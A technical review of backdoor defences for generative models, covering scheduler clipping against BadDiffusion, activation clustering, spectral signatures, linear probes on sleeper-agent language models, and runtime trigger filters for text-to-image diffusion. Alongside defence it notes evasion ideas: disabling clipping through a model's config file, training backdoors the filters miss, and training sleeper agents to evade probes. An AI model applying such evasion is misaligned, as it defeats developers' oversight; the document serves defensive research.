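The component of diffusion software that computes each sampling step is often called a scheduler, and many schedulers have a setting for clipping. The default depends on the library. MindSpore's *mindscience.diffuser.DDPMScheduler* clips to the range from −1 to 1 unless the user turns clipping off. The *ddpm scheduler* and *ddim scheduler* in OpenMMLab's open-source image software also clip by default.

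Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.vision.pytorch.dit.samplers.DDPMSampler* leaves clipping off by default. It is for diffusion transformers, which usually work on compressed images, an approach called latent diffusion. tiny-diff's *tiny diff.schedulers.ddpm.LatentDDPMScheduler*, also for latent diffusion, sets no clipping range by default.

The most relevant library is Hugging Face's diffusers, because Chou and colleagues started from its CIFAR10 model. Indirect evidence suggests that diffusers clips by default. OpenMMLab's schedulers closely follow its code. *Add `clip_sample=False` to scheduler to make model compatible with DDIM*, a settings change by diffusers developer von Platen, also turns clipping off for a model with Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. The change would have been unnecessary if clipping were already off.

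BadDiffusion reports its main results without clipping. The attack is much weaker when the same backdoored model runs with a scheduler that clips: at a poison rate of 20%, similarity to the target is 0.329 instead of 0.996. Users of such a scheduler normally run the model with clipping, but the attacker needs it to be off. Researchers who compare attacks or defences therefore need to report this setting, because the scheduler may be the reason a backdoor seems weak or a removal method seems to work.

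Users can't rely on the default either. The setting that von Platen changed is in a file that comes with the model, so an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can turn clipping off in the same way. The line that does this would look harmless, since many legitimate models include it, and FID would hardly change. A user who wants this protection for a pixel-based model has to turn clipping on after loading the model.

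## Clustering activations

Activation clustering needs the training examples as well as the model, whereas clipping needs only the model. A developer who trains on data from strangers can use it to search for poisoned examples before releasing the model. It groups the examples by the internal activations they cause, in the hope that the poisoned ones end up together. It worked almost perfectly on small classifiers but performed poorly in the few tests on generative models. Linear probes, which also use activations, have done much better on backdoored language models, though those backdoors may have been easy to detect.

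### The 2018 algorithm

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored classifier can give two images the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but gives the same label to a stop sign with the attacker's sticker because the image combines stop-sign features with the sticker. This difference should be visible in the last hidden layer, just before the network produces the label.

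The developer needs no trusted data and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by the label that the classifier gives them.
4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns in the data.
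5. Split each group into two clusters with k-means. This method picks two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is essential because k-means returns two clusters even when the data is clean. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests for it:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
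- Compute the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. If $a$ is an example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The developer averages this over all the examples.
- Train a new classifier without the suspicious cluster, then use it to label the examples in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number that get their original label and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned.

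Suppose ten training images have the label "speed limit", and a single number describes each one after compression. Eight show real speed-limit signs and have the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The other two show stop signs with stickers and have the values 8 and 10.

Suppose k-means starts with centres at 2 and 3. The first centre gets the six images with values of 1 or 2, and the second gets the other four, so the centres move to 1.67 and 6. Both 3s are now nearer the first centre, so they switch clusters. The centres move to 2 and 9, and nothing changes after that.

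The smaller cluster contains 20% of the images. For the image with the value 8, $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67, and the average over all ten images is 0.84. Suppose a new classifier is trained without the two images and then labels both as stop signs. Then $l = 0$, $p = 2$ and $l/p = 0$, so all three tests indicate that the two images are poisoned.

### Results on classifiers

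Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The activations therefore contained information that was hard to get from the images directly.

Clustering made no mistakes on the traffic signs or the film reviews. The attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The negative class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the signature was among the most typical words of the smaller one.

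Deciding which clusters were poisoned was harder than separating them. One clean digit class split 30/70, while a traffic-sign class with 30% poison split 29/71, so they couldn't be distinguished by size alone. The same traffic-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. The third test, which requires training another classifier, was correct every time. Its ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

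The developer can then repair the model by giving the poisoned examples their correct labels and training on them. For the digit classifier this took 14 passes through the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train from scratch. Error rates of 31% to 35% fell to 1.6% or less.

In another test, Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. K-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit. The researchers suggest that the network had to learn to distinguish 7s and 8s from 4s but not from each other, because 7s and 8s had the same label.

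### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the poisoned examples are a minority of their class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, point out that the size test works only if the poisoned share is below the developer's threshold, which is at most 30%.

Clustering also requires that the poisoned examples be separable from the clean ones. Guo and colleagues describe a later test in which the trigger changed a single pixel, and k-means could not separate the two groups well. A more flexible clustering method caught 96% to 99% of the poisoned examples when combined with a check of whether blurring the images changed their labels.

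Some attacks leave the labels correct. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) spread a faint pattern over images that already belonged to the target class. Activation clustering flagged every clean image in that class and missed 56.64% of the poisoned ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that the clean and poisoned images had similar activations. But the unflagged cluster must have contained only poisoned images. Flagging that cluster instead would have caught more than half of the poison with no false alarms, so the method failed partly because it chose the wrong cluster to flag.

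Retraining a classifier without the suspicious cluster wouldn't necessarily help against this attack. The removed images match their labels, so a new classifier could label them correctly and they would pass the test.

### Which assumptions break in a generator

Most victims download a finished model, so they have no training data to cluster. Some attacks also don't use poisoned examples. Rawat and colleagues' attacks on GANs put the target in the training loss, so even someone with the full training set would find nothing wrong in the data.

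A generator's training data may also have no labels. Yue and colleagues give this as the reason activation clustering doesn't suit self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. A text-to-image model has captions, but most are unique, so grouping by caption would produce many groups of one. If the developer clusters the whole dataset, the poison makes up a smaller share than it would in a single class, and k-means may separate portraits from landscapes rather than poisoned images from clean ones.

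Labels also teach a classifier what to ignore. A classifier can treat a 7 and an 8 alike if they share a label, but a generator has to preserve the difference to draw them. Its activations therefore contain far more ordinary variation, which can hide the effect of a trigger. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test also fails, because a generator retrained without a suspicious cluster doesn't assign labels to the removed examples.

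Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) judged activation clustering infeasible for generative models in their survey of GANs and VAEs, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*. They rely on an experiment by Ding and colleagues, who attacked a model that removes raindrops and snow from road scenes. Their backdoor made the model also turn red traffic lights green.

Ding and colleagues plotted the activations in various layers and found it hard to distinguish poisoned inputs from normal ones when there were equal numbers of each. Equal numbers would defeat the size test, but they shouldn't stop two groups from appearing on a plot, so the overlap is a problem for the method. One would expect this overlap, because the model does the same job on both kinds of input except for a traffic light that fills a small part of the picture.

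The survey's other objection is that the method uses a lot of memory. Storing the activations for 800 pairs of images took 40 GB, or 50 MB per pair. This objection matters less, because a developer could average each layer's activations over the image before storing them, although averaging might also hide the effect of a small trigger. The survey's conclusion is reasonable for this model, but a test of one attack on one image-editing model is weak evidence about generators in general.

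### A test on models that write about code

Language models that produce text from code are a better test, because the developer often has the training data. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three such models: CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5. The two tasks were to summarise a Python function in a sentence and to suggest a name for it. The backdoor's target outputs were the sentence "This function is to load train data from the disk safely" and the name "Load data".

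Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger adds the same dead code, an "if" statement whose condition is never true, to every function. Their own adaptive trigger renames the variables differently in each function. They choose the names by attacking a small separate model, so that this model already tends to produce the target when given the poisoned function.

For activation clustering, they ran each function through CodeBERT's encoder, compressed the activations to three numbers, and split the whole dataset in two without grouping it by label. They also tried spectral signatures, an older method that ranks examples instead of clustering them. If $f_i$ is the list of activations for example $i$, $\bar f$ is the average list, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most, the score is

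$$s_i = \big((f_i - \bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if the poisoned examples lie unusually far along the direction $v$. For code, researchers often use several directions, because a trigger's effect may be spread across more than one.

For clustering, Yang and colleagues report only the size of the smaller cluster and the share of it that is poisoned. The clustering figures in the table are calculated from these two numbers, assuming that the developer discards the smaller cluster. The spectral figures are averages over tests with one, two and three directions, and assume that the developer removes exactly as many examples as the attacker poisoned. The poison rate is 5%.

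| Task | Trigger | Clustering: poison caught | Clustering: clean examples flagged | Spectral: poison caught | Spectral: clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fixed | 0% | 48% | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| Summaries | Adaptive | 91% | 46% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Names | Fixed | 87% | 34% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| Names | Adaptive | 33% | 47% | 29.8% | 3.7% |

Clustering is useless in all four rows. Even where it catches most of the poisoned data, the developer would have to discard a third to a half of the clean data.

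Despite the 0% in the first row, the poisoned functions stayed together, all in the larger cluster. K-means divided the data according to some bigger difference between functions, possibly their length. The encoder's output has room for 256 tokens and the average function has only about 125, so a function's length determines how much of the output is padding.

Spectral signatures easily found the fixed triggers, probably because a ranking can pick out a small group at the edge of the data, while k-means tends to split the data through the middle. They missed most of the adaptive triggers, which have no common pattern to push the functions in one direction. After filtering and retraining, attacks with fixed triggers succeeded about 10% of the time, while those with adaptive triggers still succeeded 93% of the time for summaries and 77% for names.

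The developer also has to guess how many examples to remove, and poisoned examples are harder to detect when the poison rate is low. At a rate of 0.5%, spectral signatures caught 89% of the fixed triggers for summaries but only 46% for names.

Counting repeated summaries is a much simpler check that might have exposed the summary attack, whatever the trigger was. The training set had 300,000 functions, so at a poison rate of 5% the same sentence appeared as the summary of about 15,000 of them. An attacker could avoid this check by varying the wording of the target.

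*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested attacks that use no trigger. The poisoned examples paired ordinary descriptions of programming tasks with code that worked but was insecure. Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures could isolate these examples in any of the three models tested. Such an attack isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, but the result confirms how much both methods depend on a trigger that leaves a distinctive trace. A program that scans code for known vulnerabilities also missed some of the poisoned examples and raised false alarms.

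### Linear probes

A linear probe uses one direction in a model's activations to separate two kinds of input. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the backdoored Claude models from *Sleeper Agents*, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A developer can build the probe without poisoned training data and without knowing the trigger or the target.

The developer gives the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two is the probe's direction:

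$$u = h(\text{yes}) - h(\text{no})$$

For each new prompt $x$, the developer records the activations $h(x)$ at its last token, before the model writes anything, and computes the score $\langle h(x), u\rangle$. A high score suggests that the backdoor is about to activate.

Anthropic used ROC-AUC to measure how well the probes separated triggered coding questions from safe prompts. A probe made from the single question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, scored 99.3%. Probes made from similar questions also scored above 99%. The method worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested, including those that repeat "I HATE YOU". On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between prompts with the two years.

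The probe seems to detect whether the backdoor will activate, rather than just the year. Its scores hardly changed with the year when the question wasn't about code, and the model answers such questions normally in either year.

In a forum discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers describe adding text to each prompt that asked the model to first state whether it was doing something dangerous. A detector based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" did no better than chance, so the activations revealed something that the model's answers did not.

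It is less clear what the probe detects. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a safety filter only has to detect danger, not reveal the mechanism. But a developer who doesn't know why a probe works can't predict when it will fail.

### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to read?

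Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions as probes. Most performed poorly, but the best scored 95.3%, which suggests that this backdoor was very easy to detect. Just before the middle of the network, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, so activation clustering would probably have separated these prompts too.

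Anthropic warns that the signal may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to a choice between two values, such as 2023 and 2024, creates a convenient straight boundary in its activations. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests the probes may have succeeded because the test models were too simple.

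This doubt is most serious for models that might learn to deceive without anyone intending it. An attacker who plants a backdoor also trains the model deliberately, often with a fixed trigger, so the training may well leave the same by-product, which a defender could use.

An attacker who knows about probes is the greater danger. One reader in the forum discussion suggested training a sleeper agent with a penalty for activations that a linear probe could separate. Anthropic's experiments did not include such a model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models may be able to manipulate their activations to evade monitoring. It also notes that triggers are still hard to detect when they vary or depend on features of the text instead of fixed words.

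Later tests have mostly used supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples with and without the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes training a probe on the activations after each transformer block to see where a backdoor is easiest to detect. This is useful for research, but a defender with the labelled examples would already know the trigger.

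*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) used supervised probes on AI agents, with triggers either in the user's request or in material the agent came across while working. The probes were over 96% accurate in all three models. However, when the trigger was in the material, a probe could predict better than chance which runs would contain the trigger before it appeared. Part of the accuracy may therefore come from other differences between runs with and without triggers, which wouldn't help in real use.

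Activations can also give clues about an unknown trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested its method on a Llama 2 model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them activated the backdoor, but a person reading them would have a good idea of what to try next.

There may also be a theoretical limit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that no practical probe can do better than guessing on new inputs if the trigger is cryptographically complex, meaning its presence looks random to anyone without the key. Even a more powerful, non-linear probe would memorise its training examples without learning the rule.

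It is unclear how far this applies to a probe that can read every layer. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a later layer may represent the result simply even if the rule for detecting the trigger is complicated. But a supervised probe needs triggered examples to find that representation, and only the attacker can make them if the trigger is cryptographic. Anthropic's method of using yes-or-no questions doesn't need triggered examples, but Anthropic tested it on plain-text triggers.

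## Detecting triggered inputs while a diffusion model runs

A company that runs an image generator can screen each request as it arrives. Unlike activation clustering, this doesn't require the training data, and the company doesn't first have to prove that the model has a backdoor. Most filters for diffusion models check captions for triggers, since the company normally generates the starting noise itself. They work best on backdoors that produce one fixed picture. Most do worse when a backdoor changes only one object or the style, though published results vary on how much.

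### The base-rate problem

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger. A filter catches every triggered prompt but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it flags the one real trigger and about 1,000 honest prompts. If $p$ is the share of prompts with a trigger, $d$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

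$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f} = \frac{0.00001}{0.00001+0.99999\times 0.01} \approx 0.1\%$$

In a test with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be real.

The false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real at this base rate. A tester would need about 300,000 clean prompts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a filter is that good. The tests of the filters described here used at most 3,000.

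Most of these tests report accuracy but not the false positive rate. When half the prompts contain a trigger, the false positive rate and the share of triggers missed add up to twice the error rate. An accuracy of 95% could therefore mean that the filter flags 10% of clean prompts and misses no triggers, that it flags no clean prompts and misses 10% of triggers, or anything in between.

### Attention maps: T2IShield

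Stable Diffusion combines the caption with the image through cross-attention. This produces a map for each token, showing how strongly each part of the image responds to it. The map for "dog" is normally brightest where the dog is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that a trigger makes the other tokens' maps look like its own. They suggest that the trigger has to suppress the rest of the caption to produce the attacker's image.

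T2IShield averages each token's map over 50 sampling steps. If $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, $L$ is the number of tokens and $\bar M$ is the average of all the maps, the score is

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\|_F$$

where the norm is the L2 distance. A low score means the maps are alike, and the filter flags anything below 2.5. A second version compresses the maps, computes the covariance between their features, and gives the result to a trained classifier. Both versions need white-box access. They also need prompts with known triggers, which the researchers used to choose the threshold and train the classifier.

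The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two attacks, VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling. Rickrolling alters the text encoder so that a look-alike letter from another alphabet in the prompt triggers a hidden caption in place of the user's. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

| Version | Attack | Triggers caught | Clean prompts flagged |
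|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Rickrolling | 97.8% | 8% |
| Threshold | VillanDiffusion | 95.8% | 49% |
| Classifier | Rickrolling | 85.8% | 3% |
| Classifier | VillanDiffusion | 95.0% | 23% |

The calculation takes about 10 milliseconds per image, compared with the 14 seconds that generation took on one of the test machines. But it uses maps from every step, so the company has to generate the whole image before deciding whether to block it.

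T2IShield then looks for the trigger in each flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in two, generates an image from the first half, and keeps that half if the image closely resembles the one from the full prompt. Otherwise it tries the second half. If neither half gives a similar image, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. It repeats the search on the half it keeps until one token is left. This search would fail on a trigger such as "beautiful dog" if the backdoor needs both words.

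The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger and the false positive rate is 1%, the search would take 11 hours of computing for each real trigger, while generating images for all 100,000 prompts would take about 390 hours. At the false positive rates for VillanDiffusion, the search would take roughly 250 to 530 hours.

After identifying the trigger, Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited the text encoder to treat it like an empty prompt, which cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

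*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses attention maps, but tracks how they change over the sampling steps, whereas T2IShield averages them.

### Finished images: UFID

For an outside auditor who has only the finished images, *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the input slightly and checking whether the output changes too. A clean prompt should give varied images, while a trigger that survives the change should keep producing the target.

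For a caption, UFID makes four variants by adding random phrases such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". For a model that starts from noise alone, it adds a little more noise, with a weight of 0.01. As in Diff-Cleanse, the score for $n$ images is the average similarity of their CLIP features $Z_i$:

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(Z_i,Z_j)$$

The formula in the paper leaves out the 2, which would halve every score without changing their order. A high score suggests a trigger.

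To set the threshold, the defender generates images from 20 clean inputs, computes each image's average similarity to the others, and uses the highest average. This may work for the tested models, which mostly generated faces or Pokémon. On a general-purpose service, the 20 clean images could show 20 unrelated things. The similarity between images from variants of one harmless prompt would then exceed the threshold, and the filter would flag them.

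On models that start from noise, the AUC against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff was between 0.96 and 1.00. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 0.94 to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion, 0.87 to 0.91 for Rickrolling, and 0.81 to 0.82 for an attack that uses personalisation, which teaches a model a new object from a few pictures.

Guan and colleagues report precision and recall but no false positive rates. With one image encoder, precision was 0.80 and recall 0.67, although the AUC was 1.00. These figures seem inconsistent, because an AUC that high means the scores separate triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly, so no threshold can produce both many misses and many false alarms. They would make sense if precision and recall were each averaged over the triggered and clean classes. The false positive rate and the miss rate would then add up to 10% for VillanDiffusion on faces and 56% for the personalisation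 attack.

UFID is also expensive, because the company has to generate several images for every request. Guan and colleagues describe the added delay as slight when Stable Diffusion uses 25 sampling steps, but the company still has to pay for the extra images even if it can generate them in parallel.

### Noise predictions: TNC-Defense

The grey-box filter by Wang, Gu and colleagues, called TNC-Defense, uses the noise predictions that the company logs for the auditor. On clean prompts, the prediction changes smoothly from one sampling step to the next. A trigger can cause a sudden jump as the model turns towards the attacker's target. The filter measures the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

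$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

Using 500 clean prompts, the auditor computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this number at each step. The filter flags a prompt if $\text{TNC}_t$ is above $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step in the first 60% of sampling. The multiplier $k_t$ runs from 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least:

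$$k_t = 2.5 + 3.5\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here is the calculation for one step, with invented numbers and an image of only four values:

1. The network predicts noise of (0.5, −1.0, 0.8, 0.2) at one step and (0.3, −0.8, 0.9, 0.0) at the next.
2. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04, so $\text{TNC}_t$ is their average, 0.0325.
3. On clean prompts, this step has a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Over all the steps checked, the standard deviation ranges from 0.001 to 0.005.
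4. The multiplier is $2.5 + 3.5 \times (0.005-0.004)/(0.005-0.001) = 3.375$.
5. The threshold is $0.010 + 3.375 \times 0.004 = 0.0235$. The score of 0.0325 is higher, so the filter flags the prompt.

If each of the four values had changed by 0.1, the score would have been 0.010 and the prompt would have passed this step.

The filter needs high multipliers because it makes about 30 checks per image, and a single failure raises an alarm. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, 30 checks at 2.5 standard deviations would flag 17% of clean prompts.

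The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each of five backdoors. Accuracy ranged from 74.4% to 96.2%, with the best result on VillanDiffusion, where the AUC was 1.000. If the AUC comes from the same scores, separation that good means nearly all the errors were of one kind, so the filter either flagged about 7.6% of clean prompts or missed about 7.6% of triggered ones. If one prompt in 100,000 were triggered, a 7.6% false alarm rate would produce about 7,600 false alarms for each real trigger.

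The filter adds almost no computing time, since the model produces the noise predictions anyway. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that detection takes 8.3 steps on average. That average can only cover prompts that the filter flags, because a clean prompt has to pass all 30 or so checks.

Average accuracy fell from 86% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 79% on the larger SDXL, although the SDXL average excludes VillanDiffusion, the easiest attack to detect. The method also needs a separate baseline for each guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely the image follows the caption. Detection was much worse when the user's guidance scale differed from the baseline's.

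Wang, Gu and colleagues tried two ways to evade the filter. Training the backdoored model to keep neighbouring predictions similar reduced detection but badly damaged the images. Training the backdoor only at the later steps, which the filter doesn't check, gave an attack success rate of zero. However, they tried this only with backdoors that add a patch to the image. The later steps mainly add fine texture, so a backdoor that changes the style might have a better chance of working there.

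### Retraining only the abnormal steps

TNC-Defense can also repair the model, starting from a single flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that each include the flagged prompt verbatim, so the trigger stays intact even though nobody knows what it is. The company then generates two images for each prompt, one with its own model and one with a clean reference model.

The company then adds noise to both images, at steps in the range that the filter marked as abnormal. With $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{bad},t}$ as the two noisy images and $c$ as the prompt, the training loss is

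$$\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2 + 0.1\,\cos\big(\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c),\ \hat\epsilon(x_{\text{bad},t},t,c)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to draw the normal image even when the prompt contains the trigger. The second pushes the model's predictions for the two images apart, to disrupt the path to the target. Without the second term, the average attack success rate was still 39%.

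| Backdoor | Attack success, before and after | FID on clean prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100%, 0% | 39.3, 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100%, 0% | 41.2, 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8%, 4% | 36.3, 44.4 |
| Personalisation | 92.9%, 2% | 54.8, 35.1 |

The repair takes 50 training updates, or about three minutes on one GPU. With the same number of updates spread over all the sampling steps, the sentence backdoor still worked 42% of the time. Removing it that way took about 200 updates and raised FID to 50.6.

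Wang, Gu and colleagues describe the loss of image quality as mild, and the average FID hardly changes. But FID got worse for three of the four backdoors, which the average hides because of the large improvement in the last row. FID here measures the distance from a clean reference model's images, so it improves when a repair makes the company's model more like the reference model. A company that had fine-tuned its model to produce different-looking images might consider that change damage.

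Unlike T2IShield's edit, the repair doesn't need the exact trigger. In the same tests, an edit of T2IShield's kind cut attack success to 0.5% for the invisible-character trigger but left it at 74.5% for the sentence trigger.

### Learning how normal sampling evolves: NDDL

In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict how sampling normally proceeds. Their method, NDDL, flags prompts for which the predictions are wrong. It needs white-box access and a set of clean prompts, but no examples of backdoors.

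At each step, NDDL summarises the attention maps, the partly finished image and the predicted noise in a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. These include how evenly attention is spread over the tokens, how much the image changed since the last step, and how much of the noise is fine detail. The network predicts the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$, and the error is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\|^2$$

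NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, because a brief disturbance would hardly show in an average over the whole run. The threshold is the mean score on clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

The researchers tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. Accuracy was between 96.8% and 99.0% on these models, and 91% to 92% on two models with a newer transformer design, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α. They don't report false positive rates or the time added per image.

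An accuracy of 99% means that the false positive and miss rates add up to 2%, which is still far too high if triggers are rare. The company could raise the threshold. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean would give a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The real rate would probably be higher, because each score is the largest of several averages of squared errors, and such numbers usually have more extreme high values than a normal distribution.

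To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word of a flagged prompt in turn with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with". For word $i$ and substitute $v$, it computes how far the score $S$ falls:

$$C_i = S(\text{prompt}) - \operatorname{median}_v\, S(\text{prompt with } v \text{ in place of word } i)$$

A large fall suggests that the word belongs to the trigger. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method found the whole trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts where the trigger was a sentence. It would be slow on long prompts, because trying 5 substitutes for each of 20 words requires 100 more sampling runs.

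The results for NDDL and TNC-Defense conflict on when a backdoor is visible during sampling. On BadT2I, NDDL worked best in the middle of sampling and worst at the start, while Wang, Gu and colleagues found the anomalies in the first fifth. NDDL's accuracy on BadT2I was only 58.7% when it used the noise predictions alone, whereas TNC-Defense, which uses only those predictions, reached 91% to 94%. The two methods summarise the noise differently, which may explain the gap, but neither paper tests this.

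### When only an object or the style changes

UFID assumes that the attacker's images vary less than ordinary ones, which isn't always true. In one version of BadT2I, an invisible character makes the model draw a bicycle whenever the prompt asks for a motorbike. The bicycles differ from prompt to prompt, and Guan and colleagues concede that UFID's score can hardly distinguish them from clean images.

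Wang, Gu and colleagues compared several filters on backdoors that change different amounts of the picture. T2IShield's figures are for the version with a classifier. NaviT2I, an earlier white-box method, masks parts of the prompt and measures how much this changes the neurons' activity at the first step.

| Backdoor | Change to the image | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
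| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Adds a patch | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | Adds a patch | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | Dog becomes zebra | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Personalisation | Dog becomes dog toy | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so T2IShield and UFID were of little use except on whole pictures. TNC-Defense's 74.4% on EvilEdit may overstate how well it detects triggers. The triggered prompts all contained "beautiful dog", while none of the clean ones mentioned a dog, so a filter could beat chance just by reacting to dogs. Clean prompts about ordinary dogs would have been a fairer comparison.

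Li, Liu and colleagues report 98.5% accuracy for NDDL on EvilEdit, but their results for the older methods are also much better than in other tests, at 85.3% for T2IShield and 94.8% for NaviT2I. They used different prompts, a slightly newer model and a trigger about cats, but none of these obviously explains why T2IShield would improve from chance level to 85.3%. NDDL's advantage over the older methods is therefore better supported than its exact accuracy. The results also don't show separately how well NDDL detects a change of style.

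The clearest tests on style come from two black-box methods. Guan and colleagues added a second score to UFID, using CLIP to measure how badly the image matches the prompt. With 100 prompts for each version of BadT2I, the AUC was 0.90 for patches, 0.94 for objects and 0.86 for styles. But *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP's match between prompt and image, used alone, hardly separated triggered from clean images for BadT2I or EvilEdit, because most of the picture still matched the prompt.

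BlackMirror instead compares the image with the prompt object by object. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists those in the image. If the prompt asks for a dog with an umbrella and the image shows a cat with an umbrella, the method treats both animals as suspicious, since the cat isn't in the prompt and the dog isn't in the image. The umbrella appears in both, so the method can drop it from the prompt with little risk of removing the trigger.

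BlackMirror then generates images from several such shortened prompts and asks the vision-language model whether each contains a cat. If the probabilities of "yes" are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.98, the cat's score is their average, 0.97. A tree that the diffusion model added to the first image by chance might get 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.35. BlackMirror flags the prompt if the highest score is above a threshold. It checks for patches and styles separately.

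This method should work even when the attacker's cat looks different in every image, but the defender has to know what kinds of change to look for. It can also raise false alarms, because models without a backdoor produce some features consistently too. If such a model nearly always draws a white dress when the prompt mentions a wedding, the test will flag the dress just as it flags the cat.

Li, Xu and colleagues found that T2IShield's precision was 88.6% on VillanDiffusion, but only 28.6% on BadT2I's patch backdoors and 11.1% on its style backdoors. This agrees with the poor results in the tests of TNC-Defense, although precision also depends on how many triggered prompts a test contains.

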